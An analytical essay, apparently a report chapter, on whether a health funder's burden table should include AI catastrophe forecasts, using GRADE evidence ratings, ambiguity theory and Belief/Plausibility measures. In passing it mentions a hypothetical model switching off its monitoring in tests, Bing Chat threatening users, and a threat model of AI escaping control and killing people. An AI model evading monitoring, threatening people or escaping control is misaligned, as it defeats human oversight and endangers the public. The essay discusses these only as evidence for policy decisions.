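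An evidence hierarchy turns this preference into a ranking. Randomised trials rank near the top because chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Observational studies rank lower because patients who chose a treatment may already have been healthier. In 1979 a Canadian task force on health examinations put expert opinion on the lowest level, and some hierarchies still do. JBI's *Evidence from expert opinion Definition*, part of a manual for reviewers of health research, says early advocates of evidence-based healthcare were "brutally explicit" in rejecting opinion as a basis for decisions. Whether a low rank is a reason to leave a forecast of AI catastrophe out of a burden table depends on what the ranking measures.

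### How GRADE rates evidence

The most widely used system is GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Its users rate the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. A high rating means that they are very confident the true effect is close to the estimate. Trials start at high and observational studies at low. Five problems can lower the rating:

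- **Risk of bias:** the studies have flaws in their design or conduct.
- **Inconsistency:** their results differ and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness:** they cover different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question.
- **Imprecision:** they recorded too few events to give a narrow range.
- **Publication bias:** researchers or companies have probably held back unfavourable results.

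According to *Developing clinical practice guidelines*, the rating of evidence can be raised if the association is very strong, if the effect grows with the dose, or if the remaining biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, give the example of nine studies of compression stockings on long flights. Among low-risk passengers, stockings cut symptomless deep vein thrombosis from 10 cases per 1,000 to 1, with high certainty. They also seemed to cut clots in surface veins from 13 per 1,000 to 6, but the certainty was moderate because the confidence interval ran from 2 to 15. Swelling fell by 4.7 points on a ten-point scale, from an average of between 6 and 9. This large improvement was rated low certainty because the researchers had used an unvalidated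 measure without blinding. A low rating means that the estimate may be wrong in either direction, not that the effect is small.

### Expert opinion and expert evidence

GRADE has no level for expert opinion. The GRADE handbook treats an opinion as an interpretation of evidence and advises guideline panels to find out what evidence the expert is interpreting. Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman give the example of a surgeon who reports having operated on 100 patients with prostate cancer, none of whom died of it. They count that report as weak evidence and the surgeon's claim that prostatectomy is effective as an opinion.

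They applied the distinction to catastrophic antiphospholipid syndrome, a disease so rare that there was little research on its treatment. Guideline organisers had experts report on a structured form how many patients they had seen and how large an effect each treatment had. The organisers pooled the answers, treated them like a series of case reports and rated them very low as evidence. The panel used them anyway, because doctors needed advice and each doctor alone would have relied on even fewer cases.

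If an AI researcher reported that a model tried to switch off its monitoring in 7 of 100 test runs, that would be expert evidence. A forecast of a 1% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 is an opinion. GRADE users would ask the forecaster for the observations behind the 1%, such as test results, accidents and the history of other technologies. They could rate some of those, but the step from the observations to the 1% would still be a judgement.

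Medicine does not strictly follow its official position on expert opinion. Nagavci, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *The Semmelweis Framework*, report that 66% of organisations that write guidelines use expert opinion, mainly where evidence is lacking, compared with 42% of those that use GRADE. *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* examined 32 guidelines that allowed expert opinion and found that 448 of their 1,465 recommendations relied on it or on a level of evidence that included it. The share that relied on opinion alone is probably smaller, because half of the guidelines put opinion on the same level as weak studies.

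Nagavci and colleagues think hiding the use of opinion is worse than using it openly. They propose four classes of recommendation. The last is for cases where a panel has only individual case reports, clinical experience or reasoning about mechanisms. The panel may still make a recommendation, but it must label the recommendation and complete a checklist of safeguards. The forecast of AI catastrophe would fall into this class.

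### Where an AI forecast lands

If the committee ignored GRADE's distinction and rated the LEAP experts' forecast for rapid progress (1% by 2030) as if it were an observational study, the forecast would start at low certainty.

| Factor | What a rater would find | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Nobody has tested the panel's accuracy on events this rare | Down |
| Inconsistency | Informed groups differ more than a hundredfold about the risk by 2100 | Down |
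| Indirectness | The observations concern weaker AI systems, smaller harms and other technologies | Down |
| Imprecision | There are no past catastrophes to count | Down |
| Publication bias | Researchers have published low forecasts as well as high ones | No change |
| Very strong association | The death toll is imagined, so it is not an observed effect | No change |
| Dose and response | Forecasts rise with the assumed speed of AI progress, but this is a pattern in opinions | No change |
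| Biases that hide the effect | Forecasters' biases could push the figure either way | No change |

A rater might be more lenient about inconsistency. The handbook recommends separate estimates when a difference between patients explains why studies disagree. For example, surgery on a narrowed neck artery helped patients with symptoms and severe narrowing but not those with moderate narrowing and no symptoms. LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios work in a similar way, but they do not explain the gap between the sceptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration, since both groups expected powerful AI this century.

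Any one of the first four problems would lower the forecast's rating to very low. The others make no further difference because a rating cannot fall below that level, as NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence* notes. The median forecast of a 339-member panel therefore gets the same rating as a stranger's guess. GRADE separates strong trials from weak ones well, but it does not help the committee choose between AI forecasts.

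### The argument for exclusion

Opponents of the AI row can build a serious case on this rating. A public funder has a fixed budget, so money for one cause comes out of another. If it moves money from spending that strong evidence shows will save patients to a cause supported only by opinion, it gives up lives it would probably have saved for lives it can only guess it will save. The experts' sincerity doesn't make their opinions reliable, because doctors who recommended useless treatments were usually sincere too. *Striving for High‐Quality Clinical Guidelines*, a 2026 editorial in a gastroenterology journal, calls expert opinion "inherently subjective, prone to bias" and demands that contributors use GRADE strictly. A firm rule also protects a committee from being swayed by its most persuasive members.

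The argument is sound for a hospital that has to choose between a proven stroke treatment and a speculative AI project. A research funder rarely faces that choice, because it pays for studies whose results nobody knows yet. If high-certainty evidence already showed that a new stroke drug worked, there would be little reason to fund another trial of it. The stroke row has the advantage of a better count of the people harmed, despite its modelled inputs, but that count is not evidence that the next grant for stroke research will save anyone.

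GRADE does not exclude weak evidence. The stockings table lists the low-certainty result for swelling next to the high-certainty result for clots, with a rating for each. Weak evidence mainly limits how strongly a panel may recommend something. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) state that recommendations should be conditional when certainty is low, "under all but special circumstances". A committee that followed this practice would include the AI row, mark it "very low", and not let it move money automatically. Opponents can fairly reply that the rating may be left out, because policymakers already receive many burden estimates without their uncertainty intervals and a one-word rating is just as easy to drop.

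### Treatments and hazards

*Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) describes GRADE as a way to summarise evidence comparing alternative care options. A funder that wants to know the likelihood of a disaster is asking a different question, and trials are not always the best evidence for it.

*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that followed more than 97,000 people after a colonoscopy and found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. The study had no control group, which would normally mean a very low rating. But these injuries hardly ever happen within a given 30 days to people who have not had the procedure, so the study gives high-certainty evidence of the risk. An estimate of a hazard's probability can therefore receive the top rating without a trial, as long as researchers can count the cases.

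Even a count of zero can be good evidence if there were enough chances for the event to happen. None of the 2,821 passengers in the stockings studies died, and Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues allow a high rating for a result like this. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the largest risk per trial that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If an event has not occurred among 2,821 passengers, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is 0.11%. After nine trials without the event, the limit is 28%. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that these successes encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings. The nine flights alone could not have ruled out a one-in-four risk. The record for AI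 is even harder to use because each generation of systems is more capable than the last and so does not repeat the same trial.

GRADE's usual question, whether an intervention works, does apply to the research that an AI row might lead a committee to fund. The lives such research would save are the probability of the catastrophe, times the deaths it would cause, times the share of the risk that the research removes. Suppose a grant would save 1,000 lives if the committee spent it on a disease, and would remove one thousandth of the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills 820 million people. Both effects are invented. The AI grant does better if the probability of catastrophe is above

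1,000 / (0.001 × 820,000,000) = 0.12%.

If the grant removes only one ten-thousandth of the risk, the threshold rises to 1.2%. The committee would need evidence about this share as much as about the probability, but it has hardly any evidence about the share. Disease research is uncertain too, but funders can look at what earlier grants produced, such as the drugs that cut AIDS deaths. Opponents can use the evidence hierarchy to make a stronger case against particular AI grants than against the row itself.

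### Parachutes and evidence about mechanisms

Supporters of the row can answer that people often know things without trials. Smith and Pell (2003), in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, searched medical databases for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. The paper satirises readers who treat a lack of trials as a lack of knowledge.

People trust parachutes partly because of evidence about mechanisms, or how a cause produces its effect: physics explains how a canopy slows a fall. People also know that someone who falls from a plane without a parachute usually dies, and the difference a parachute makes is too large for bias to explain. Very large effects can be convincing in medicine as well. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses a trial of the drug dostarlimab in which the tumours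 of the first 12 patients with a certain type of rectal cancer disappeared on every conventional measure. The trial had no control group, but even if half of such patients would have recovered without the drug (an invented and generously high figure), the chance of all 12 doing so would be 1 in 4,096.

Doctors tend to overestimate how obvious a treatment's benefits are. *The use and meaning of the parachute metaphor in biomedicine* identified 21 articles from 2016 to 2020 that compared a medical practice to a parachute, whose benefit is clear without a trial. Researchers had run trials of 14 of these practices. The trials refuted seven of the claims, supported five and gave mixed results for two. The failures included vitamin D for critically ill patients and hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. The most effective practice improved the outcome for 44 patients in 100, while a parachute saves nearly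 everyone.

The count is slightly unfair to the doctors. One of the seven "refuted" claims was that scanning critically ill patients is common sense, but the trial compared immediate whole-body scans with ordinary imaging, not with no scans. The seven practices without trials may also include some real parachutes, since few doctors would withhold a treatment that obviously saves lives in order to test it. Even so, the doctors' sense that a benefit was obvious was a poor guide.

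The argument for AI catastrophe is mostly about a mechanism in which a system much more capable than people could acquire goals that conflict with theirs, escape their control and then kill them. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration disagreed about most of these steps. Parachutes are accepted without trials because people have seen what happens in falls without them. Nobody has observed a comparable AI catastrophe, so the argument is not exempt from testing in the same way. It is still evidence of a kind, and it would become stronger if researchers confirmed some of the steps. Sceptics also rely on untested mechanisms when they say that society will adapt in time or that killing everyone is too difficult.

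In 2018 Yeh and colleagues ran a randomised trial of parachutes in which the volunteers agreed to jump only because the plane was parked on the ground. The trial found that parachutes made no difference to deaths or serious injuries. Similarly, years without an AI catastrophe give sceptics no evidence that later systems are safe if the systems in use during those years could not have caused one.

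### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

Lawmakers have had much the same argument about regulation. The International AI Safety Report, written by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls their problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for better evidence, the harm may arrive first.

Casper and colleagues argue that requiring a very high standard of evidence consistently leads to neglect of the kinds of risk for which evidence is scarcest. Some evidence is missing because companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. The AI industry also pays for much of the research. Some harms to society are hard to study in a laboratory, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it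 happens.

Casper and colleagues add that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor advised the US Congress against action on tobacco until there was "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 Fred Singer called the science of climate change too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print these statements next to a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill, and invite readers to guess which is which.

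The similarity is a reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it is little evidence about whether AI is dangerous. By 1965 doctors could compare the deaths of smokers and non-smokers. The ozone layer is a closer precedent, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led others to look. But that prediction came from chemistry that other scientists could check, and no comparable theory gives a probability of AI catastrophe. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings proved right, and a fair test would also include false alarms.

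Critics of early action worry about the opposite bias. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants governments to keep to their existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. If a lack of evidence counts as a reason to act, the case for action is strongest for the least understood threats, and people can invent those without limit. Using expected burden makes this worse, because someone who changes a story from the death of a tenth of humanity to the death of everyone multiplies the expected deaths by ten without any new evidence, unless the committee also lowers the probability.

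Conflicts of interest do not show which side is right, because both sides can have them. Casado's firm invests in technology companies. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* calls for high standards of evidence, and Casper and colleagues complain that five of its seventeen authors had company affiliations that it did not list. But Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman also count a person's own research and professional loyalties as conflicts of interest, and an AI safety researcher who supplies a forecast may later apply for the grant that the forecast informed.

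The two camps' positions are closer than their slogans. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, for example, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they see it as a reason to introduce process regulation sooner, because rules such as compulsory incident reports and registration of advanced models produce the missing evidence. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* likewise reserves its high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy".

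If the standard of evidence should rise with the size of the commitment, a modest grant to study AI risk needs much less support than a large transfer from disease research. Such a grant produces evidence and doesn't require a probability estimate. A committee could accept everything Casper and colleagues say, pay for better tests of AI systems, and leave the AI row out of the table.

### What incidents and tests can establish

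The International AI Safety Report lists scams, fake intimate images, biased decisions and privacy violations among the documented harms AI already causes. It finds only partial evidence for AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological attacks, and for loss of control over AI systems. A funder could count the victims of the documented harms much as it counts other injuries, but the total would provide little evidence about a catastrophe.

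Tests of AI models provide evidence about more serious dangers, but usually about only one of the steps leading to them. For an AI-assisted biological attack to kill 820 million people, the model must give would-be attackers help they could not get elsewhere, someone must want to use it, they must succeed in making and releasing the pathogen, and it must spread despite every attempt to stop it. Researchers can test the first step with a randomised trial that gives one group of volunteers the model and another group only the internet, and this evidence could earn a high rating. Past attacks offer some information about the second and third steps. There is no precedent for the fourth, because no attack has caused an outbreak of that size.

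Suppose a trial raises the probability of the first step from 10% to 90%, and experts' estimates for the other three steps together range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Before the trial, the probability of catastrophe was between 0.0001% and 0.1%. Afterwards, it was between 0.0009% and 0.9%. The trial gives the committee good evidence that the risk is nine times higher than it thought.

Medical tables have a milder version of this problem. The stockings cut the risk of a clot by about nine-tenths, so they prevent 9 clots per 1,000 passengers if the initial risk is 1% and 18 if it is 2%. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues warn that the printed intervals leave out uncertainty about that initial risk. A mistake about it might double the estimate for stockings, but the highest and lowest estimates for the biological attack still differ by a factor of a thousand after the trial, and a larger trial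 of the same kind would not bring them closer.

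## Ambiguity: deciding when the probabilities are not known

A committee that has compared the forecasts and graded the evidence may still have a range of probabilities whose highest value is a thousand times its lowest, and it has to divide the money anyway. Economists now usually call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished it from risk, where people know the probabilities.

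Ordinary diseases involve some ambiguity too. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) report that five online calculators put a 70-year-old smoker's ten-year risk of heart disease between 25% and 53%, even though doctors have observed a great many heart patients. Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe vary far more, and theorists disagree about whether it is sensible to treat a wide range of probabilities differently from a single number.

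### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns that each hold 100 red and black balls. One has 50 of each colour, and the player knows nothing about the mix in the other. She bets on a colour, draws a ball from one of the urns, and wins $100 if the colours match. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but whichever they choose, they would rather draw from the urn with the known mix.

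No probability can explain both preferences. If the player avoids betting on red in the unknown urn because she thinks its chance is below 50%, she must think the chance of black is above 50%. She should then want to bet on black in that urn, but she avoids that bet too.

Ellsberg's other example needs only one urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion.

| Bet | Winning balls out of 90 | Chance of winning |
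|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 60 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 2/3 |

People often prefer "red" to "black" and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". If the probabilities of the three colours are *r*, *b* and *y*, the first preference implies that *r* > *b*. The second implies that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and therefore that *b* > *r*, so no probabilities are consistent with both preferences.

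Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, though he cites a similar experiment by another economist that supported them. Many people still chose the known urn when its odds were made slightly worse, for instance with only 49 winning balls in 100. They also kept to their choice after Ellsberg had shown them the contradiction.

He explained the pattern by the quality of people's information. Ambiguity is high when information is scarce or unreliable, or when it is plentiful but conflicting. He gave the results of research and development as a likely example. Forecasts of AI catastrophe fit the description well, since the committee has many of them and they disagree.

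### The Bayesian reply

Ellsberg's players break the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms for rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. The principle holds that if two options give the same result in some case, that case should not affect the choice between them. When the ball is yellow, "red" and "black" both lose, while "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" both win. Yellow should therefore not affect either choice, so a player who prefers "red" to "black" should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

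Savage proved that anyone who obeys all his axioms chooses as if she assigned a single probability to each event and maximised expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. On this view, a committee that trusts forecasts of 0.01% and 10% equally should use their average, about 5%. Ellsberg imagines a defender of Savage objecting that anyone who then worries about the worst case is "double-counting" it, because the average already includes it.

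There is also an argument that the player has no reason to pay for the known urn. She can bet on the unknown urn and toss a fair coin to choose the colour. If that urn holds 70 red balls, her chance of winning is half of 70% plus half of 30%, which is 50%. The chance is the same for any other mix.

The coin works because red and black are interchangeable. Gilboa and Marinacci point out that most real problems have no such symmetry. "Catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" are not interchangeable, and a funder cannot flip a coin to make its grant equally useful in both cases. They also object that Savage's axioms require a chooser to have a probability without determining which one. A committee could obey every axiom with a probability of 0.01% or 10%, and its estimates of expected deaths would differ by a factor of a thousand. Coherence is a good reason to be consistent across decisions, but it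 does not supply the probability for the AI row.

Reasonable people differ on whether to follow the axioms, so appealing to their choices has not settled the argument. The economist Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms, while Savage broke his own axioms when Ellsberg tested him.

### Choosing by the worst probability

If the committee cannot settle on one probability, it can decide with the whole range. The best-known rule for this is maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) set out in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. It gives an option *f* the value

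V(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)].

Here *C* is the set of probabilities that the chooser considers possible, *u* measures how good each outcome is, and E*ₚ* is the average of *u* if *P* is the right probability. For each option, the chooser calculates the expected value under every probability in *C* and keeps the lowest result. She then picks the option whose lowest result is highest.

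This rule reproduces the choices in Ellsberg's urn. The lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for "red" and 0 for "black", so she picks "red". It is 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow", so she picks "black or yellow".

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms. They kept most of the Bayesian axioms but weakened independence, which says that mixing two options with the same third option should not reverse a preference between them. They required this only when the third option has the same value whatever happens. They also assumed that people like to hedge, meaning that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. The coin toss in the unknown urn is such a hedge.

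Maxmin ranks options only by their lowest expected value, so a forecast that one eccentric forecaster supports can count for as much as one that most of the panel shares. Ellsberg had proposed a milder rule, which takes a weighted average of the expected value under the chooser's best estimate of the probabilities and the worst expected value that seems reasonable. The more she trusts her estimate, the less weight she gives to the worst case.

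### The smooth model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let the chooser give some probabilities more weight than others. Their formula is

V(*f*) = E*_μ*[ φ( E*_π*[*u*(*f*)] ) ].

The term E*_π*[*u*(*f*)] is the option's expected value if a particular probability *π* is right. The function φ turns that value into a score. The chooser then averages the scores, using weights *μ* that reflect how strongly she believes each *π*.

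The shape of φ represents her attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, she behaves like a Bayesian with a single averaged probability. If φ flattens as values rise, a fall in expected value lowers the score by more than an equal rise increases it, so she prefers options that do reasonably well under every probability. As φ curves more sharply, her choices approach maxmin.

In an earlier draft, Klibanoff and colleagues describe a manager who hears different chances of success from different experts and trusts some more than others. A committee with conflicting AI forecasts is in much the same position. Under the smooth model, unlike under maxmin, the committee would have to state separately how much it trusts each forecast and how cautious it wants to be.

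Denti and Pomatto (2022) study the special case in which the chooser believes that data could eventually reveal the true probability. Repeatedly drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back would do that. A committee has no comparable series of draws for AI catastrophe, so its weights may always be a matter of judgement.

### A research grant against a health programme

A committee again faces the hypothetical choice between AI research that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk of a catastrophe killing 820 million people and health spending that saves 1,000 lives. This time the health spending is certain to save them, and the committee considers any probability of catastrophe between 0.01% and 10% reasonable.

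If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the research averts

*p* × 820,000,000 × 0.0001 = 82,000 × *p*

expected deaths. That is 8.2 at the bottom of the range and 8,200 at the top. A Bayesian funds the research if her single probability is above the break-even point of about 1.2%.

A committee using the maxmin rule must check both ends of the range. The table counts expected deaths from the catastrophe together with the 1,000 people the health programme would save.

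| | Fund neither | Fund AI research | Fund health programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths at 0.01% | 83,000 | 82,991.8 | 82,000 |
| Expected deaths at 10% | 82,001,000 | 81,992,800 | 82,000,000 |
| Smallest expected number of lives saved | 0 | 8.2 | 1,000 |

If the committee judges by total deaths, the worst probability is 10% whichever option it chooses. At 10%, the research leaves 7,200 fewer expected deaths than the health programme, so the research is the better choice.

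If the committee judges by the difference its grant is guaranteed to make, the worst case for the research is a 0.01% probability of catastrophe, because there is then hardly any risk to reduce. The research averts at least 8.2 expected deaths and the health programme saves 1,000 people, so the committee would choose the health programme.

The committee applied the same rule to the same range twice and got opposite answers. Ambiguity aversion therefore supports neither side until the funder says what it wants to be cautious about.

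The smooth model shows how cautious the committee would have to be to reject the research. The table assumes that the committee gives equal weight to 0.01% and 10% and judges by lives saved. It shows how many lives a programme would have to be certain of saving to be as good as the research.

| Attitude to ambiguity | Equivalent number of lives saved for certain |
|---|---|
| Neutral (φ is a straight line) | 4,104 |
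| Mildly cautious (φ is the square root) | 2,182 |
| More cautious (φ is the logarithm) | 259 |
| Maxmin | 8.2 |

With the square root, for instance, the average of √8.2 and √8,200 is 46.7, the square root of about 2,182, so a mildly cautious committee would still choose the research over the 1,000 lives. Only a strongly cautious committee would choose the 1,000 lives. If the committee judged by total deaths instead, more caution would lead it to give more weight to the 10% forecast and to value the research more than a neutral committee would.

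### Doubt about whether the research works

So far the committee has been sure that the research reduces the risk by one part in 10,000. More realistically, the reduction could be anything from zero to that amount. The worst case for total deaths is then a 10% risk and research that achieves nothing. In that case, expected deaths are 82,001,000 if the committee funds the research and 82,000,000 if it funds the health programme, so the health programme is the better choice by this standard too.

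The result would reverse again only if the committee were confident that the research removes at least 1/82,000 of the risk. That share is tiny, but hardly any evidence supports a minimum above zero.

The result reverses because the committee does not know the research's chance of success. If the research were known to have a 50% chance of working and otherwise did nothing, it would avert 4,100 expected deaths at the 10% probability and still be the better choice. It would be the better choice with any known chance of success above about 12%.

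Opponents of funding AI research can use this argument, but it also applies to stroke research, since nobody can guarantee that the next trial will save anyone. A funder that tolerates that ambiguity in stroke research needs another reason to reject AI research, such as a much lower chance of success or a much smaller likely effect.

### Caution about the world or about one's own contribution

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) examine the choice between these two kinds of caution. They argue that benevolence means wanting the world to go better. A donor who is cautious about the difference she herself makes has a different aim, and the two aims can conflict.

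Their example again uses a known urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, and an unknown urn with, say, between 40 and 60 black balls out of 100. Someone will draw one ball from each. Two donors each choose an urn. One wins if the ball from their chosen urn is black, and the other wins if the ball from theirs is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn saves slightly more, say 10.5.

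Each donor calculates that they would save an expected 0.5 × 10 = 5 lives with the known urn, but possibly as few as 0.4 × 10.5 = 4.2 with the unknown urn. Both choose the known urn, and exactly one of them wins and saves 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would still have won, and would have saved 10.5 lives. By avoiding ambiguity in their own results, the donors made certain that they would save fewer lives between them.

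The example is relevant to public funding, which comes from many agencies, but it does not show that AI research is a good investment. The ambiguity cancels out in the example because one donor wins whenever the other loses, whereas grants for AI safety would mostly do well or badly together, depending on how large the risk is. The example does show that an agency can't assume that being cautious about its own results is best for the public.

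Greaves and colleagues do not claim that wanting to make a difference is always wrong, and they consider whether the desire might come from wanting one's life to be meaningful. That motive may excuse a private donor, but it does not excuse a committee spending taxes. The committee may have other reasons to want results it can point to.

Judging a grant by the difference it makes has another weakness for a committee, because the decision can depend on which programme is already funded. Suppose the health programme is already running and a member proposes to move its money to AI research. The effect could be anything from 992 more expected deaths to 7,200 fewer, so a maxmin committee keeps the health programme. If the AI research is already running and a member proposes to move its money to health, the effect could be anything from 7,200 more expected deaths to 992 fewer, so the same committee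 keeps the research.

Ellsberg noticed that his own rule had a similar bias towards familiar strategies, even risky ones, and against innovations. At NIH, where past spending already explains most of the variation in current spending, this bias would strengthen the tendency to repeat past allocations.

Judging by total deaths avoids the problem, since the totals are the same whatever the committee funded last year, so it is the better standard for a body that is supposed to serve the whole population. The committee might still not choose AI research under this standard, because it is still uncertain whether the research works.

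### Reporting Belief and Plausibility

The committee could also change what the table reports. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes that experts report more than a single probability. Lohn defines Belief as the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and Plausibility as what remains possible after subtracting the evidence that it will not.

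His example is a six-sided die. The player has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, but not the other three.

- Belief in a star is 1/6, because she knows of one star among six faces.
- The probability of a star is 1/3 if she assumes that the unseen faces are like the seen ones.
- The Plausibility of a star is 4/6, because all three unseen faces could have one.

If she turned over the other faces, all three numbers would be equal. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures her ignorance, and the roll of the die adds ordinary chance.

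For AI, an expert would divide a total of 1 among evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against, leaving out ignorance. A forecast of 25%, the initial median among the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration, can therefore reflect a lot of evidence or very little.

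| Reading of a 25% forecast | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert knows a lot | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The expert knows very little | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the concerned participants could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, even though their forecasts differed by a factor of 250, if they disagreed only about the evidence against it and how much they did not know. Nobody asked the participants for these judgements, so this is only a possibility. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability, and also ask how strong the evidence for the event is and how strong the evidence against it is.

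The weak point is the step from evidence to probability. In the lower row of the table, the 25% is based on only 0.4% of the information the expert would need, and the formula assumes that the missing 99.6% would support the same probability. If she instead divided the missing share evenly between the two outcomes, her probability would be 49.9%. The two extra questions are worth asking even if a committee rejects the formula.

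### What a burden table could do with the pair

Multiplying each figure by 820 million deaths gives 205 million for the well-informed expert. For the poorly informed expert, it gives 820,000 using Belief and about 818 million using Plausibility, so the AI row could rank below foodborne disease or above every disease in the table, depending on which figure is used.

If the committee treats Belief and Plausibility as the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities, it is using maxmin again. A committee worried about total deaths would use the Plausibility of 0.997, at which the research grant in the example averts about 82,000 expected deaths. A committee that wanted to be sure of making a difference would use the Belief of 0.001, at which the grant averts 82, fewer than the health programme. Lohn warns that the pair does not always mark the limits of a probability, especially when experts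 conflict. Gilboa and Marinacci observe that most of the literature on such measures does not deal with decisions.

A threat that nobody has examined has no evidence against it, so its Plausibility is 1. Ranking by Plausibility alone would therefore put the least studied threats at the top of the table, while ranking by Belief alone would put them at the bottom, much as an empty cell does now.

Combining several experts' judgments requires further choices. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's judgment is "I don't know", their combined Belief is 0.32 and the Plausibility is 1. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives 0.042 for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule, which treats disagreement as ignorance, gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. These rules also require the experts' evidence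 to be independent, but AI forecasters have often read the same arguments. Lohn suggests a different method for shared evidence, similar to averaging, and accepts that the wide variation in results between methods is an important shortcoming.

The pair would be most useful as a label beside the AI forecast in a burden table, much as WHO prints an interval beside its estimate of foodborne deaths. A wide gap between the two figures would indicate that the forecast comes mostly from ignorance, and that studies to narrow the gap may be a better use of money than projects that assume a particular risk. It would not show how much the committee should spend on those studies.

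### Plans that do not survive new information

Rules that depart from Savage's axioms can lead people to abandon their own plans. For example, a player who uses maxmin is betting on the urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. She prefers "black or yellow", which has a known 2/3 chance of winning, to "red or yellow". Someone then draws a ball and tells her it is not yellow, and she may change her bet.

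There were 30 red balls and anywhere from 0 to 60 black ones. Red now has a chance of at least 1/3, while the chance of black could be zero. She therefore switches to red, although she had planned to bet on black in this situation.

If she foresees the switch, she has a reason to refuse the news and would even pay to avoid it. The news would lead her to give up "black or yellow", which has a 2/3 chance of winning, for "red or yellow", which guarantees only a 1/3 chance.

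Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that this aversion to information and a sensitivity to sunk costs are serious reasons not to treat Ellsberg's choices as rational. The objection is especially awkward for a research funder, whose job is to buy information. Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that such behaviour reflects trade-offs that arise naturally when people face ambiguity. The player refuses the news to protect a plan she has good reason to prefer today.

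Choosing the range of probabilities to fit the order in which information will arrive partly repairs maxmin. For this urn, the range would have to combine every possible chance of "not yellow" with every possible chance of red among the balls that are not yellow. The player would then stick to her plans, but she would have to treat the chance of red as anything from 1/9 to 1, even though she knows that exactly a third of the balls are red.

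A committee can reduce the problem by deciding before a study how it will respond to each possible result, and then keeping to that decision. A Bayesian committee would not need to bind itself this way, because it would still judge its original plan to be the best one as evidence came in. This advantage is probably the best practical argument for using a single probability, even a rough one.

### Who sets the range

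The range of possible probabilities in Ellsberg's urn is known, because anywhere from 0 to 60 of the balls could be black. Nobody can find the range for AI catastrophe by counting. Published median forecasts for 2100 run from 0.12% to 20%, individual forecasts go much further in both directions, and someone has to decide which are reasonable.

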